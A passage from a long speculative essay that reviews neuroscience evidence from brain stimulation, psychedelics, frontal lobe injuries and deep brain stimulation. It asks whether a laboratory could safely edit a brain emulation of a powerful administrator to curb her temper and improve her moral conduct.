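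Two stimulation studies in Darby and Pascual-Leone's review suggest other ways of changing how people treat outsiders. People normally punish outsiders more harshly than members of their own group for failing to cooperate. In one study, magnetic pulses over the right temporoparietal junction, behind and above the ear, reduced this difference. In the other, a current meant to excite the middle of the prefrontal cortex reduced racial bias on a test of how quickly people sort words and faces. Of the studies in the review, this one came closest to weakening an aversion to a particular group, but a change in sorting speed doesn't show that people would treat others more fairly.

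### Psychedelics

Some philosophers doubt that adjusting one emotion at a time will ever improve anybody. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) gives this doubt as one reason for interest in drugs such as LSD and psilocybin. These drugs temporarily loosen the brain's usual patterns of connection, which might help a person reconsider habits in many parts of life at once. Users have reported becoming more patient and compassionate, but these are self-reports, and the philosophical case is far more developed than the evidence from any trials of moral conduct.

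Streicher and colleagues also mention that psychedelics can make people more suggestible and more vulnerable to unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders. That danger is greater for a future ruler. Whoever guided the administrator through such an experience might leave her with a new loyalty as well as more patience, and she might not be able to tell where either came from.

### No single moral capacity

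Darby and Pascual-Leone found 48 studies that used brain stimulation to investigate moral behaviour. They conclude that moral conduct depends on several processes rather than a single capacity that could be strengthened. These processes include aversion to harm, attention to others' intentions and willingness to follow social norms. Changing one of them can improve behaviour in one situation and worsen it in another.

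When researchers disrupted the right temporoparietal junction, people became more lenient towards someone who had tried to kill and failed, apparently because they gave less weight to that person's intention. Exciting the region made people more forgiving of accidents in one study, but it made them blame successful harm more in another, where the researchers also dampened the left side. An editor might want to adjust this region because the administrator must not punish a surgeon for an honest mistake. Too little activity there might lead the administrator to excuse a failed coup, and the two studies that increased activity do not clearly agree on what too much would do.

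Part of the difficulty is that the tests record people's choices but not their motives. A current meant to excite the left side of the prefrontal cortex made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while one aimed at the middle made women, but not men, more willing. Someone may refuse the sacrifice because she cares more about the victim or because she cares less about the people she could save, and these two motives would lead her to rule very differently.

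Darby and Pascual-Leone think that changing some of these processes could improve behaviour on average, and that people who start with unusually weak moral motives might benefit most. This is little help to the assembly, because the administrator has no obvious shortage of moral motives, and a change that improves behaviour on average could still be disastrous in the few decisions that affect millions of people.

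### From an hour to years in office

*tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* (Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies of single sessions of direct current stimulation. Currents meant to excite the brain increased helpful tendencies by g = 0.27 (g is d adjusted for small samples), and currents meant to dampen it reduced them by 0.19. An effect of 0.27 means that there is about a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who received the current would score higher than one who did not, compared with 50 percent if the current had no effect.

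Some of the studies measured empathy or the ability to infer what others are thinking, rather than helpful behavior. In a simpler analysis, excitatory current had an effect of 0.16. Excluding these studies reduced the effect to 0.13, and the confidence interval then included zero. Yuan and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, although Darby and Pascual-Leone had suspected that many failed experiments went unpublished.

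If it lasted, a small shift could still matter in a ruler who made thousands of decisions a day. Yuan and colleagues report that changes in brain activity can last more than an hour after about ten minutes of stimulation. At full speed, the administrator would live through an hour in less than four seconds of the region's time. The drug experiments also used single doses and tested people while the drug was active.

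An edit need not wear off, because the laboratory could leave the altered numbers in place. But none of these experiments shows how a brain responds when such a change lasts for months. As a faithful emulation kept learning, it might gradually cancel the edit, or form habits around it that would remain even if the laboratory reversed it.

A trait also has to appear in more than one kind of situation. The generosity in Ruff and colleagues' experiment did not, because it depended on the threat of punishment. Citalopram had a broader effect, reducing shocks to both the stranger and the volunteer, but every choice was still a trade between money and shocks. Nobody tested whether the volunteers treated their coworkers any better the next day.

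The laboratory would need evidence from a much longer trial. Volunteers would take a drug or a placebo for months, and colleagues who did not know which they were taking would report how they behaved, both under supervision and when they thought nobody could hold them to account. Such a trial is feasible, because many people already take drugs like citalopram for years. For now, much of the evidence about lasting character changes comes from people with brain injuries or with electrodes implanted to treat a disease.

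## What frontal injuries and deep brain stimulation show about unintended change

People can live for decades with a damaged brain, so their families and doctors see the long-term effects. Although these injuries were not meant to improve anyone, an edit to the administrator's brain would also change part of it permanently. The patients show what else such a change may affect.

### What the frontal lobes contribute

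Much of the evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, point out that the area has no agreed borders and that patients' injuries differ, because they come from tumours, burst blood vessels, strokes and head wounds.

The area seems to help people judge what their options are worth. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players win or lose money by drawing cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Players can't keep an exact running total for each deck, but healthy players gradually learn to avoid the bad decks and begin to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand. In other experiments, similar patients discounted future rewards more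 steeply than healthy people, kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of, and failed to adjust when a choice stopped being rewarded. A ruler with these problems might keep funding a hospital scheme long after it had failed.

Small differences in the location of a brain injury can change its effects. In one study, patients with brain injuries felt unusually little regret on learning that a gamble they had turned down would have paid better. In another, patients with ventromedial damage felt normal regret. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that the injuries in the first study extended sideways into a neighbouring area. An edit that spread into that area might leave the administrator less able to regret her mistakes.

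### The legend of Phineas Gage

In September 1848 Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont, was packing explosive into a rock when the charge went off and drove an iron rod more than a metre long through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. He was talking within minutes, and Loring and Meador quote an early newspaper report that he was rational and free from pain. But twenty years later his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that an efficient and shrewd foreman had become so fitful and profane that his friends found him "no longer Gage".

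The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan reviewed the records for *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000) and found that very few facts about Gage's character survive, from before or after the accident, and that many popular accounts contradict them. Gage worked at a stable in New Hampshire for about 18 months. In 1852 he moved to Chile, where he looked after horses and drove a six-horse coach between Valparaíso and Santiago for some seven years. Macmillan thinks that Gage's worst changes were temporary, not lifelong as later writers often claimed, and that the job's daily routine helped him regain his social skills.

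If Macmillan is right, Gage is poor evidence that a frontal injury permanently ruins character. Gage's case also suggests that behaviour can keep changing for years after the damage has stopped. A laboratory that tested the administrator only in the first weeks after an edit might see a problem that would later fade, or miss one that had yet to develop.

### Knowing what is right

Patient EVR is a better-documented example. He was prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour and he was left with ventromedial damage on both sides. He then became too disorganized to keep a job and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His marriage ended, and he soon began a short-lived relationship with a disreputable partner. Eventually he had to move in with his parents. Yet he matched or outperformed healthy people on almost every standard test of intelligence,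 language and attention. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described him in 1985, called his condition "acquired sociopathy".

EVR kept his moral knowledge while his conduct collapsed. In *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge* (1991), Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether he had forgotten how people ought to behave by giving him awkward social situations and moral dilemmas to discuss. He could think of solutions, predict their consequences and give mature moral reasons at least as well as healthy people. But the tests only required him to talk about choices, not to make them and then live by them as he had to in his own life.

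An edit could do the same to the administrator. She might explain clearly why a ruler should not sell hospital contracts to her friends, but do so anyway.

People injured in early childhood can be worse off. In *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. People may need this part of the brain to learn moral rules but not to remember them, though two cases are too few to be sure.

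Damage later in childhood has had mixed results. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a 40-year-old man, injured at nine, who was impulsive and behaved inappropriately but had some insight into his condition. A gentle, introverted teenager in *Late recovery from acquired sociopathy* became severely antisocial after an injury to the left front of his brain. Nine years later his antisocial behaviour was becoming rare. He took more care of his family than before, and was more outgoing and assertive. His doctors attributed his recovery partly to his youth and partly to the injury having spared the ventromedial area.

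The administrator learned her morals long ago, so she resembles EVR more than Anderson's patients. But her emulation would face questions that no one has faced before, such as how long a minister may reasonably keep a much faster mind waiting. If an edit weakened her sense that an outcome was bad, she might keep her old principles and never develop the new ones she needed.

### Aggression and crime

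The Vietnam Head Injury Study has a larger sample, made up of men who were healthy before shrapnel or bullets entered their brains. *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression* (Grafman, Schwab and colleagues, 1996) compared 279 of them with 57 uninjured veterans. A relative or close friend, usually a wife, filled in a questionnaire about each man's behaviour more than ten years after his service. Men with ventromedial damage scored higher for aggression than both the uninjured men and those with injuries elsewhere in the brain.

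Most of this aggression was verbal. In some groups of patients, up to 60 percent of relatives said the man was easily annoyed, but even among relatives of men with purely frontal injuries, no more than 14 percent said he got into fights. Neither the amount of brain lost nor intelligence explained the difference. Men with damage only to the middle of the frontal lobes did about as well on the armed forces' intelligence test as the uninjured men.

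Schneider and Koenigs report that veterans with these same ventromedial injuries had lower rates of depression. An edited administrator might therefore feel better than she had in years, and honestly say so, while treating her staff worse.

*Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2017) identified 17 patients in the medical literature whose crimes were clearly linked in time to a brain lesion, an area of damaged or abnormal tissue. Fifteen had no record of crime before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape or murder. Nine of the lesions were in the middle or lower part of the frontal lobes, but others were in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and no single region was damaged in every case.

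To find out what the lesions had in common, the researchers used brain scans of healthy people at rest. They found each lesion's location in the healthy brains and looked for other places where activity rose and fell with activity there, or did the opposite. All 17 locations were connected to the same two areas, the lower orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) and the front of the temporal lobes. As a group, they were also connected to regions that people use to make moral decisions, judge what things are worth and work out what others are thinking, but not to regions for empathy or for cognitive control, which includes holding back a response. The researchers got nearly the same result from 23 other cases in which the timing was less clear.

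An editor could therefore change one part of the brain and damage conduct through its effect on another. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* distinguishes two patterns of injury behind aggression. One, centred on the ventromedial area, was found in 25 of the 30 patients who had committed crimes, but also in 22 patients with no reported crimes. Dolan (2025), in *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior*, reports that damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres joining the frontal and temporal lobes, was more common in people who became criminal after a lesion. If that is right, weakening a connection can be as harmful as damaging the areas it joins.

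These findings can't be used to predict crimes. Doctors tend to publish a case when a patient with a lesion has done something terrible, and an expert told the Science Media Centre that there are probably many patients with similar lesions who haven't. Michael Fox, one of Darby's co-authors, said that nobody yet knew the method's predictive value (Harvard Gazette, *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior*, 2017). The evidence linking specific brain regions to specific traits is weaker still. In the case reports collected in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, frontal damage was present in all five patients who became impulsive and all five who became apathetic.

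Several traits can also change at once. *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region* (2000) describes seven patients whose relatives or friends rated them on 30 characteristics. They had blunted emotions and apathy, among other problems, more often than people injured outside the frontal lobes. An editor who reduced activity in the ventromedial prefrontal region to make the administrator less excitable might also make her less interested in governing.

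### Injuries that seemed to help

A few people appear to become nicer after a brain injury. The best evidence is a University of Iowa study of 97 patients who had had a stroke, the removal of a benign tumour or a similar event (King, Manzel and colleagues, 2020, *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*). Once each patient's condition had settled, a family member or friend rated them on social behaviour, irritability, lack of emotion, distress and the ability to plan and organize. Twenty-two patients had improved, 54 had got worse and 21 had not changed (Jarrett, 2018, *When personality changes from bad to good*).

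One of the 22 was a woman who had a tumour removed at 70. Her husband, who had known her for 58 years, said that she had been stern and irritable and was now happier and more talkative than ever. Another, a man of 30, needed surgery for an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. He had been short-tempered and gloomy, but afterwards he laughed, joked and was "more passive and easy going".

Improvement was most consistently linked to damage at the very front of both frontal lobes and in an area further up on the right. The people who improved had also been more difficult beforehand. King and colleagues suggest that the damage may have dampened previously extreme emotions. This is the most encouraging result in the injury literature for the laboratory, because it shows that a lasting physical change to the brain can be followed by a milder temper.

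This finding is far from showing that anyone could produce the improvement on purpose. More than twice as many patients got worse as got better. The raters described the patients' earlier characters from memory, after seeing how they had turned out. Some of the improvement may also be a statistical artefact, because people who get an unusually bad first rating tend to get a more ordinary one next, even if they have not changed. A slow-growing tumour might have made a patient irritable for years, in which case the surgeon was undoing damage. King and colleagues counted improvement in any one of the five areas, so a patient could count as improved by becoming calmer without becoming fairer.

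The raters were also judging someone they knew as a spouse, parent or friend. Passivity that may make a husband easier to live with might lead a ruler to sign whatever her ministers put in front of her.

Changes to the brain can produce behavior that looks virtuous without a virtuous motive. Live Science's *Generous to a Fault* describes Mr. A, a department manager at a large corporation, who became excessively generous after a stroke. He could no longer manage his money or return to his job. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* includes a decorated soldier who, after a head injury in Vietnam, gave large sums to people on the street until a probation officer took charge of his finances. He had also been arrested for shoplifting, and his parents found him sarcastic and emotionally remote. Perhaps he gave money away because he had stopped caring about it, not because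 he had started caring about strangers. Both men might have looked morally improved in the experiments that measured generosity by how much people gave to a partner.

Contentment can also come with impairment. *Positive Emotions from Brain Injury* (Mendez and Parand, 2020) describes a 63-year-old man who had often been depressed and suicidal before a gunshot wound destroyed much of his right frontal lobe. Afterwards he was happy and fond of puns, but his memory was impaired.

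### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is closer to an edit than an injury is, because doctors choose the target and can adjust the dose afterwards. A surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and connects them under the skin to a generator, usually in the chest, which sends out more than a hundred electrical pulses a second. For Parkinson's disease, a common target is the subthalamic nucleus, a structure about a centimetre long that helps control movement. Other parts of the nucleus, only millimetres from the target, belong to circuits for thought and emotion, so a current meant to stop a tremor can affect those as well.

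The nucleus also seems to help people pause before a difficult choice. In *Hold Your Horses* (2007), Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients with the stimulation on sped up when two options were almost equally good, where people normally slow down. The patients' medication did not cause this impulsiveness, but it made them worse at learning from choices that turned out badly. Either problem would be serious in the administrator, but a laboratory would have to correct them in different ways.

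*Behavioural Changes After Bilateral Subthalamic Stimulation in Advanced Parkinson Disease* (2006), a systematic review by Yasin Temel and colleagues covering nearly 1,400 patients, estimated how common such side effects are. About 8 percent had depression, and 4 percent had mania or a milder form of it, with unusually high spirits, restlessness and poor judgement. Apathy, aggression and personality changes each appeared in fewer than one patient in 200.

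Those last figures are probably too low, because a review can count only what the original teams looked for and reported. Stéphane Thobois and colleagues looked specifically for apathy in *Non-motor Dopamine Withdrawal Syndrome After Surgery for Parkinson's Disease* (2010), and 34 of their 63 patients developed it in the year after surgery. They attributed the apathy mainly to the large cut in medication that the surgery allowed.

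### The dispute over personality change

By the 2010s many ethicists were writing that deep brain stimulation changes who patients are. In 2018 Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence of this. They described the literature as a bubble, because a growing number of theoretical papers discussed changes in personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity and the self, but very few studies of patients supported them.

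Several critics replied, including Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera in *It's Not Just Counting That Counts*. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) thought that Gilbert's team had weakened but not refuted the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality, and considered how ethicists could match the strength of their claims to the evidence. Savulescu, who had argued for moral bioenhancement, was a co-author.

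Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2020), in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, answered that unsupported warnings could frighten patients away from a treatment that would help them. They still considered unintended changes a critical ethical concern and agreed that researchers needed better ways to measure them.

The existing measurements are inconsistent. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe an early study by Jean-Luc Houeto and colleagues, who used the Iowa questionnaire for personality change. Personality traits had improved in 35 percent of patients and worsened in another 35 percent, and 62.5 percent had moderate to severe problems in their social lives. In a later study by the same group, patients were less depressed and anxious, but their personality traits and social adjustment had not changed. Another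 team found more apathy and disinhibition, though its sample was not representative.

Interviews give more vivid accounts of such changes but don't reliably show how common they are. Some participants in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* said that they or their relatives had become impulsive, irritable, euphoric or more selfish. One man began to cry at films for the first time. Some of these changes disappeared within months, while others lasted. Philip Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten patients and their spouses for a 2019 paper and found them divided over whether the stimulation had caused the changes. Many thought it had brought back the patient's real or younger self.

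Gilbert and his colleagues are right that nobody should quote these stories as if they were rates, but a shortage of studies is not evidence of safety. A patient who can barely walk may reasonably accept an unknown risk to their personality to be able to move. The assembly has less reason to accept such a risk, because the administrator has no disease for an edit to relieve and millions of other people would bear much of the risk.

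Psychiatric patients are a closer comparison with the administrator, because their doctors are trying to change how they think and feel. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* notes that a change of personality usually counts as a side effect when treating a movement disorder, but may be part of recovery from obsessive-compulsive disorder. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients with this disorder for *Becoming more oneself?* and discuss how hard it is to define a change of personality in people whose illness already affects how they think and act. The laboratory would have the same difficulty after editing the administrator's temper. If she argued less with her ministers, she could be calmer, as intended, or she could have become indifferent.

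### The electrode, the disease, the tablets or the marriage

A patient who changes after surgery may have changed for other reasons. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, stress that Parkinson's disease itself affects brain regions involved in emotion, motivation, inhibition and judgement. It can cause depression, anxiety, apathy and delusions in people who have never had an operation, so a patient who grows apathetic five years after surgery might have done so anyway.

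Medication is another possible cause. Most patients take drugs that replace or imitate dopamine, and some of these can lead to compulsive gambling. Stimulation relieves many of the same symptoms, so doctors can usually reduce the dose after surgery. Claire Ardouin and colleagues reported in 2006 on seven patients whose gambling stopped after the operation, as their medication came down. Thobois's patients became apathetic because they lost drugs that had been keeping up their motivation. The change in dose may explain much of both effects, though someone comparing these patients before and after surgery might attribute them to the electrodes.

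Families also have to adjust. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues found in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (2006) that 17 of 24 patients had marital difficulties after surgery, even though their movement had improved. If a man no longer wants help from the wife who has nursed him for ten years, she may call him selfish when he has merely become able to go out alone. He may also really have become selfish, and she would describe him the same way in both cases.

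Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. If a patient becomes manic an hour after a doctor raises the current, and calms down when the doctor lowers it, the current is the likely cause. Slow changes are harder to explain. The administrator would have no progressive brain disease and take no tablets, but she would be adjusting to having no body, running at a new speed and holding far more power, all at about the same time as the edit. If she became colder, the laboratory could easily blame the wrong cause.

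### What switching it off can undo

Stopping deep brain stimulation does not undo what a patient did under it, though doctors often call the treatment reversible because they can turn off the current. *Manipulation of Mental Competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts that he would still have owed with the current off. When his doctors adjusted the current to end the mania, he could no longer get out of bed. They let him decide while the stimulation was off and his judgement was sound, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

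A patient may also refuse to have the change reversed. Mosley and his colleagues took the title of their paper from one participant's warning, "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down". Someone who feels energetic and confident for the first time in years has reason to object, and the administrator would have the power to act on her objection.

The laboratory could do what no doctor can and restart her emulation from a state saved before the edit. But if she had closed hospitals or imprisoned a critic in the meantime, the patients and the prisoner would still have suffered, and she would have to answer for decisions she could not remember. If the laboratory took a week to discover the fault while she ran at full speed, restoring her would also erase 19 years of her life. Reversing only the edit would preserve her memories, but it would also leave in place any habits she had formed around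 it.

Reversing an edit is therefore most useful before she has any power. Once she is in office, it limits future harm but cannot make a risky edit safe to try.

### Who notices first

EVR's doctors could see from his life that something was wrong, but some patients cannot see it in themselves. Schneider and Koenigs list lack of insight among the usual effects of ventromedial damage. People with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the front and sides of the brain, lose their emotional connection to others. According to Scientific American's *When Character Crumbles*, they also lose their self-awareness, so they do not know what they have lost. The Vietnam veterans with damage just above the eyes tended to be less aware of their aggression than their families were. The laboratory therefore could not safely rely on the administrator's own report that she felt like herself.

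Relatives are better placed to notice changes, but they do not always report them. When Grafman and colleagues asked families an open question about disturbing changes, only about a quarter of those who had reported aggression on the detailed questionnaire mentioned it again. The researchers suspected that the veteran was sometimes in the room. Of the men who told a neurologist they had never been violent, 18 percent had a relative or friend who disagreed, while only 32 percent of those who admitted violence had one who also mentioned it.

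If the administrator ran at full speed, no biological relative could share her daily life, and her ministers might be too frightened to complain. The laboratory would need to run her at human speed for months before and after the edit, among people who had known her for years. It would have to ask them privately about specifics, such as whether she still apologized after losing her temper.

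## How an edit to an emulation would be made

The laboratory would have every number in the administrator's emulation on file and could change any of them in a moment. But it would have to know which numbers to change to weaken her temper, and it could have built the emulation without finding that out.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Brain emulation relies on copying a brain without necessarily understanding how it works, which makes it difficult to edit the result safely. Similarly, someone could copy a contract letter by letter in a language she can't read, but she couldn't safely change the rent. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that engineers mainly need a database of the brain's parts and connections, along with rules for how each part changes over time. If both are accurate, they argue, the behaviour will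 appear when the program runs, even if nobody can explain it. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that designers of ordinary AI have to find a substitute for a whole brain, while the makers of an emulation need only a substitute for brain cells, which take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out.

Sandberg and Bostrom admit that engineers would need some understanding of how the brain works to decide which details to record and to test the result. An editor would need far more than the builders' knowledge of how a synapse works, because they would have to know what billions of synapses do together when, for example, a minister contradicts the administrator.

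### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Even an emulation that behaved just like the administrator might not work the way her brain did. In 2026 Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington used the wiring of a worm to make a simulated fruit fly walk, and called the result a "digital sphinx". According to The Transmitter, the fly's body sent sensory signals to a simulation of *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs. An artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps those that earn a better score.

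A worm's wiring did not evolve to control six legs, so most of the skill must have come from the trained translator. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said that even 300 neurons hold enough information for deep learning to find patterns that move the legs realistically. He suggested that anyone with a walking fly should check whether a randomly connected brain would do as well.

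Parts of a model can also be active without affecting behaviour. Eon Systems calls the activity in its virtual fly's visual system "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does. An engineer who edited those neurons would see almost no change in the virtual fly's behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that they don't matter in a real fly.

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, carried out the kind of check that Cowley recommends, without any trained translator. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and compared each with 30 scrambled versions that kept some of its general structure. Many scrambled networks produced a rhythm as strong as the real one or stronger. Real wiring was better at making opposing muscles take turns. The researchers measured this with a score

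S = average of −ρ(e, f)

where e and f are the activity of the neurons driving two opposing muscle groups, and ρ is the correlation between them. Pairs in which either group was barely active counted as zero. A positive score means that one group tends to be active while the other rests. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and their best scrambled rivals 0.14 and 0.08.

Rhythm alone would therefore have been a poor test of the fly model, and an emulated administrator could pass similarly poor tests. She might speak fluently, recognize her colleagues and shout at the same people the original would, even if different processes caused the shouting. An edit based on sound knowledge of human brains could then have an entirely different effect on her than on the original.

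### From hormones to lessons

Guan and colleagues' model also shows how a coarse edit differs from a fine one. Leaving aside noise and outside signals, the input to each neuron is

g(E − βH)

where E is the excitation arriving from other neurons, H is the inhibition, and g and β are single numbers that apply to the whole network. Raising β strengthens inhibition everywhere at once. A finer edit would change one of the connections that contribute to E or H, and one of the two fly models has 462,650 of them.

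The coarsest edit to the administrator would change a simulated hormone or neurotransmitter throughout her brain. The laboratory would have to know where the chemical acts and what it does to each kind of cell, but nothing about her particular memories or habits. The drug trials are the closest evidence, and they suggest that such an edit would be imprecise. Citalopram, for example, made people pay more to spare a stranger from shocks, but also to spare themselves.

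A scan might not supply even this much knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electron microscopes reveal little about which transmitters a neuron uses or which receptors it has. Most brain models also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how groups of neurons respond. Expansion microscopy could help, because it swells the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope and preserves labels that identify molecules. But the laboratory could not raise serotonin in an emulation if the engineers had never modelled it.

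A more specific edit would alter the receptors for a chemical in one region, changing how strongly that region responds to it. Researchers have done something like this in prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, were more affectionate towards their partners and took more care of unfamiliar pups, so changing one region affected at least two kinds of behaviour. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a newer tool that turns genes up or down in adult voles without cutting their DNA, which brings such experiments closer to an adjustable edit. To use the method on the administrator, the laboratory would need to know what the region does in her brain, including any functions it didn't want to change.

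Changing selected connections would be more specific still and would require the most knowledge. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues gave mice cocaine in a particular place and labelled cells that were active while the mice were there. The labelled cells made up 6 percent of the cells in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. When the researchers silenced those cells with light, other cells became active instead, and the mice lost their preference for the place.

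The laboratory could try the same approach by recording every neuron while the administrator lost her temper. But the recording would include cells that recognized the minister's face, chose her words and raised her voice, along with any that made her angry. A preference for one place is also much simpler than a temper, which appears with different people for different reasons. The laboratory would have to find what her outbursts had in common and check that she didn't use the same connections for courage or urgency.

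Guan and colleagues' simulation gives an idea of what a mistake at this level might do. They moved some of the inputs to leg motor neurons from one muscle group to the opposing one, while barely changing how much excitation and inhibition each neuron received. In the first fly, moving 14 percent of the input roughly halved the coordination score, and moving 27 percent made it negative, so that opposing muscles pulled together. Swapping inputs within the same muscle group did little harm. The second fly's results pointed the same way but missed some of the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The rhythm survived in both flies, so someone watching only for rhythm would not have noticed the damage.

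The last option is to arrange experiences from which the emulation can learn, without changing the numbers directly. This is not strictly an edit, because the emulation's own learning would determine which connections change. The laboratory would need an accurate model of learning and some idea of what teaches patience, but not a map of her brain. A lesson can be as specific as how to listen to one particular critic, but nobody can be sure what a pupil will learn from it. There is plenty of evidence from schools and psychotherapy that experience changes people, though often less than intended.

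Arranged experience can also be cruel. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, the company makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It also adjusts her life history so that her new values feel like her own. The administrator might prefer an honest change to her connections.

### What an editor gains over a surgeon

The laboratory could change one number in the emulation by exactly 3 percent and leave every other number as it was, whereas a surgeon can't stop an electrode's current from spreading into neighbouring tissue. The laboratory would still have to find out what the change does, because a small change may have a large effect. *Nonlinear and sex-specific effects of V1aR deletion on juvenile social behavior* (Aspesi, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared young hamsters with two working copies of the gene for a vasopressin receptor, one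 copy or none. Twenty minutes after smelling two other hamsters, animals with two copies or none could tell a familiar scent from a new one, but those with one copy could not. Males with one copy also kept further away from an aggressor the day after losing a fight.

These hamsters had carried the change throughout their bodies since conception, so they may have developed differently in ways that an edited adult would not. Still, the laboratory could not safely assume that making half an edit would halve the risk.

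The laboratory could also record all the activity in the emulation's brain, which no one can do with a living brain, and restore an earlier saved state if the edit went wrong.

The greatest advantage of editing an emulation may be that the laboratory can compare it with an unedited copy. The laboratory could start two copies from the same saved state, edit one and show both the same insulting letter. The copies would share a past and a mood, which no two patients in a drug trial do. Sandberg and Bostrom warn, however, that emulations may behave differently because of noise or chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they matter, and note that even three neurons can behave chaotically. The laboratory could give both copies the same simulated noise, but chaos could amplify the small difference made by the edit itself. If one copy paused before answering, for example, the other person might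 say something different, and the copies' experiences would diverge from there. The laboratory would therefore have to repeat the comparison many times to distinguish the edit's usual effect from chance.

None of this would show the laboratory which connections produce which character traits. A complete recording would show that a particular neuron fired 40 times during an argument, but not whether it contributed to anger or to finding the right word. It would also be hard to work this out from somebody else's brain. Mineault points out that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. Two people may both be short-tempered because of quite different connections. Experiments on the administrator's own copies could gradually show how her connections affect her character, but the first edits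 would be partly guesses.

### How an edit could spread

An edit could most simply cause unintended changes by altering circuits that do several jobs. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to move an image on a screen, and got water when they were right. Activity related to the image appeared in fewer areas, but activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. Activity in an area does not prove that the task depends on it, and researchers have sometimes silenced apparently important areas without much effect on behaviour. But if so much of a mouse's brain responds to a drop of water, an editor is unlikely to find a part of the administrator's brain that responds only to getting her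 own way.

The brain may also adapt to an edit. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (Torok, Luebbert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a region that zebra finches need for singing. The birds sang almost normally for a day or two. By the tenth day their song bore no resemblance to the original, but by about the seventieth it had returned, even though the silenced neurons had not recovered and activity in the region was still abnormal. Researchers who stopped testing on the second day would have concluded that the change was harmless, while any who started on the seventieth might have concluded that it had no effect on the song.

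At full speed, the emulation would experience 70 days in about an hour and 40 minutes, so the laboratory could easily wait. But the emulation might not adapt as a living brain does. When the finches' songs were at their worst, the number of microglia, immune cells that may help to reorganize synapses, had roughly tripled. If the engineers had left such cells out of the administrator's emulation, it might never recover from a change that a living brain could overcome.

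Berendzen and Manoli (2022), in *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, report that drugs blocking oxytocin receptors in adult voles disrupt the bond between mates, yet voles born without working receptors still form bonds. The latter may have adapted as they grew up, with other genes compensating for the missing receptors. Other possible explanations are that the drugs affected something besides the receptors, or that bonding depends on several systems, any of which can work without oxytocin. An edit to the administrator would come in adulthood, like the drugs, but would be permanent, like the missing receptors, so neither experiment shows how she would respond after ten years.

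New learning can spread an edit as well, even if the brain does not compensate and the edit affects only the intended feeling. People learn what is worth doing partly from how it feels afterwards. A standard formula for this kind of learning is

new V = V + α(r − V)

where V is how rewarding someone expects an activity to be, r is how rewarding it turns out to be, and α is the speed of learning. An edit to r would gradually change V, and V helps to decide what she tries next. By the time the laboratory looked for the edit's effects, many of them could be in connections that it had never touched.

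### Making it less enjoyable to dominate people

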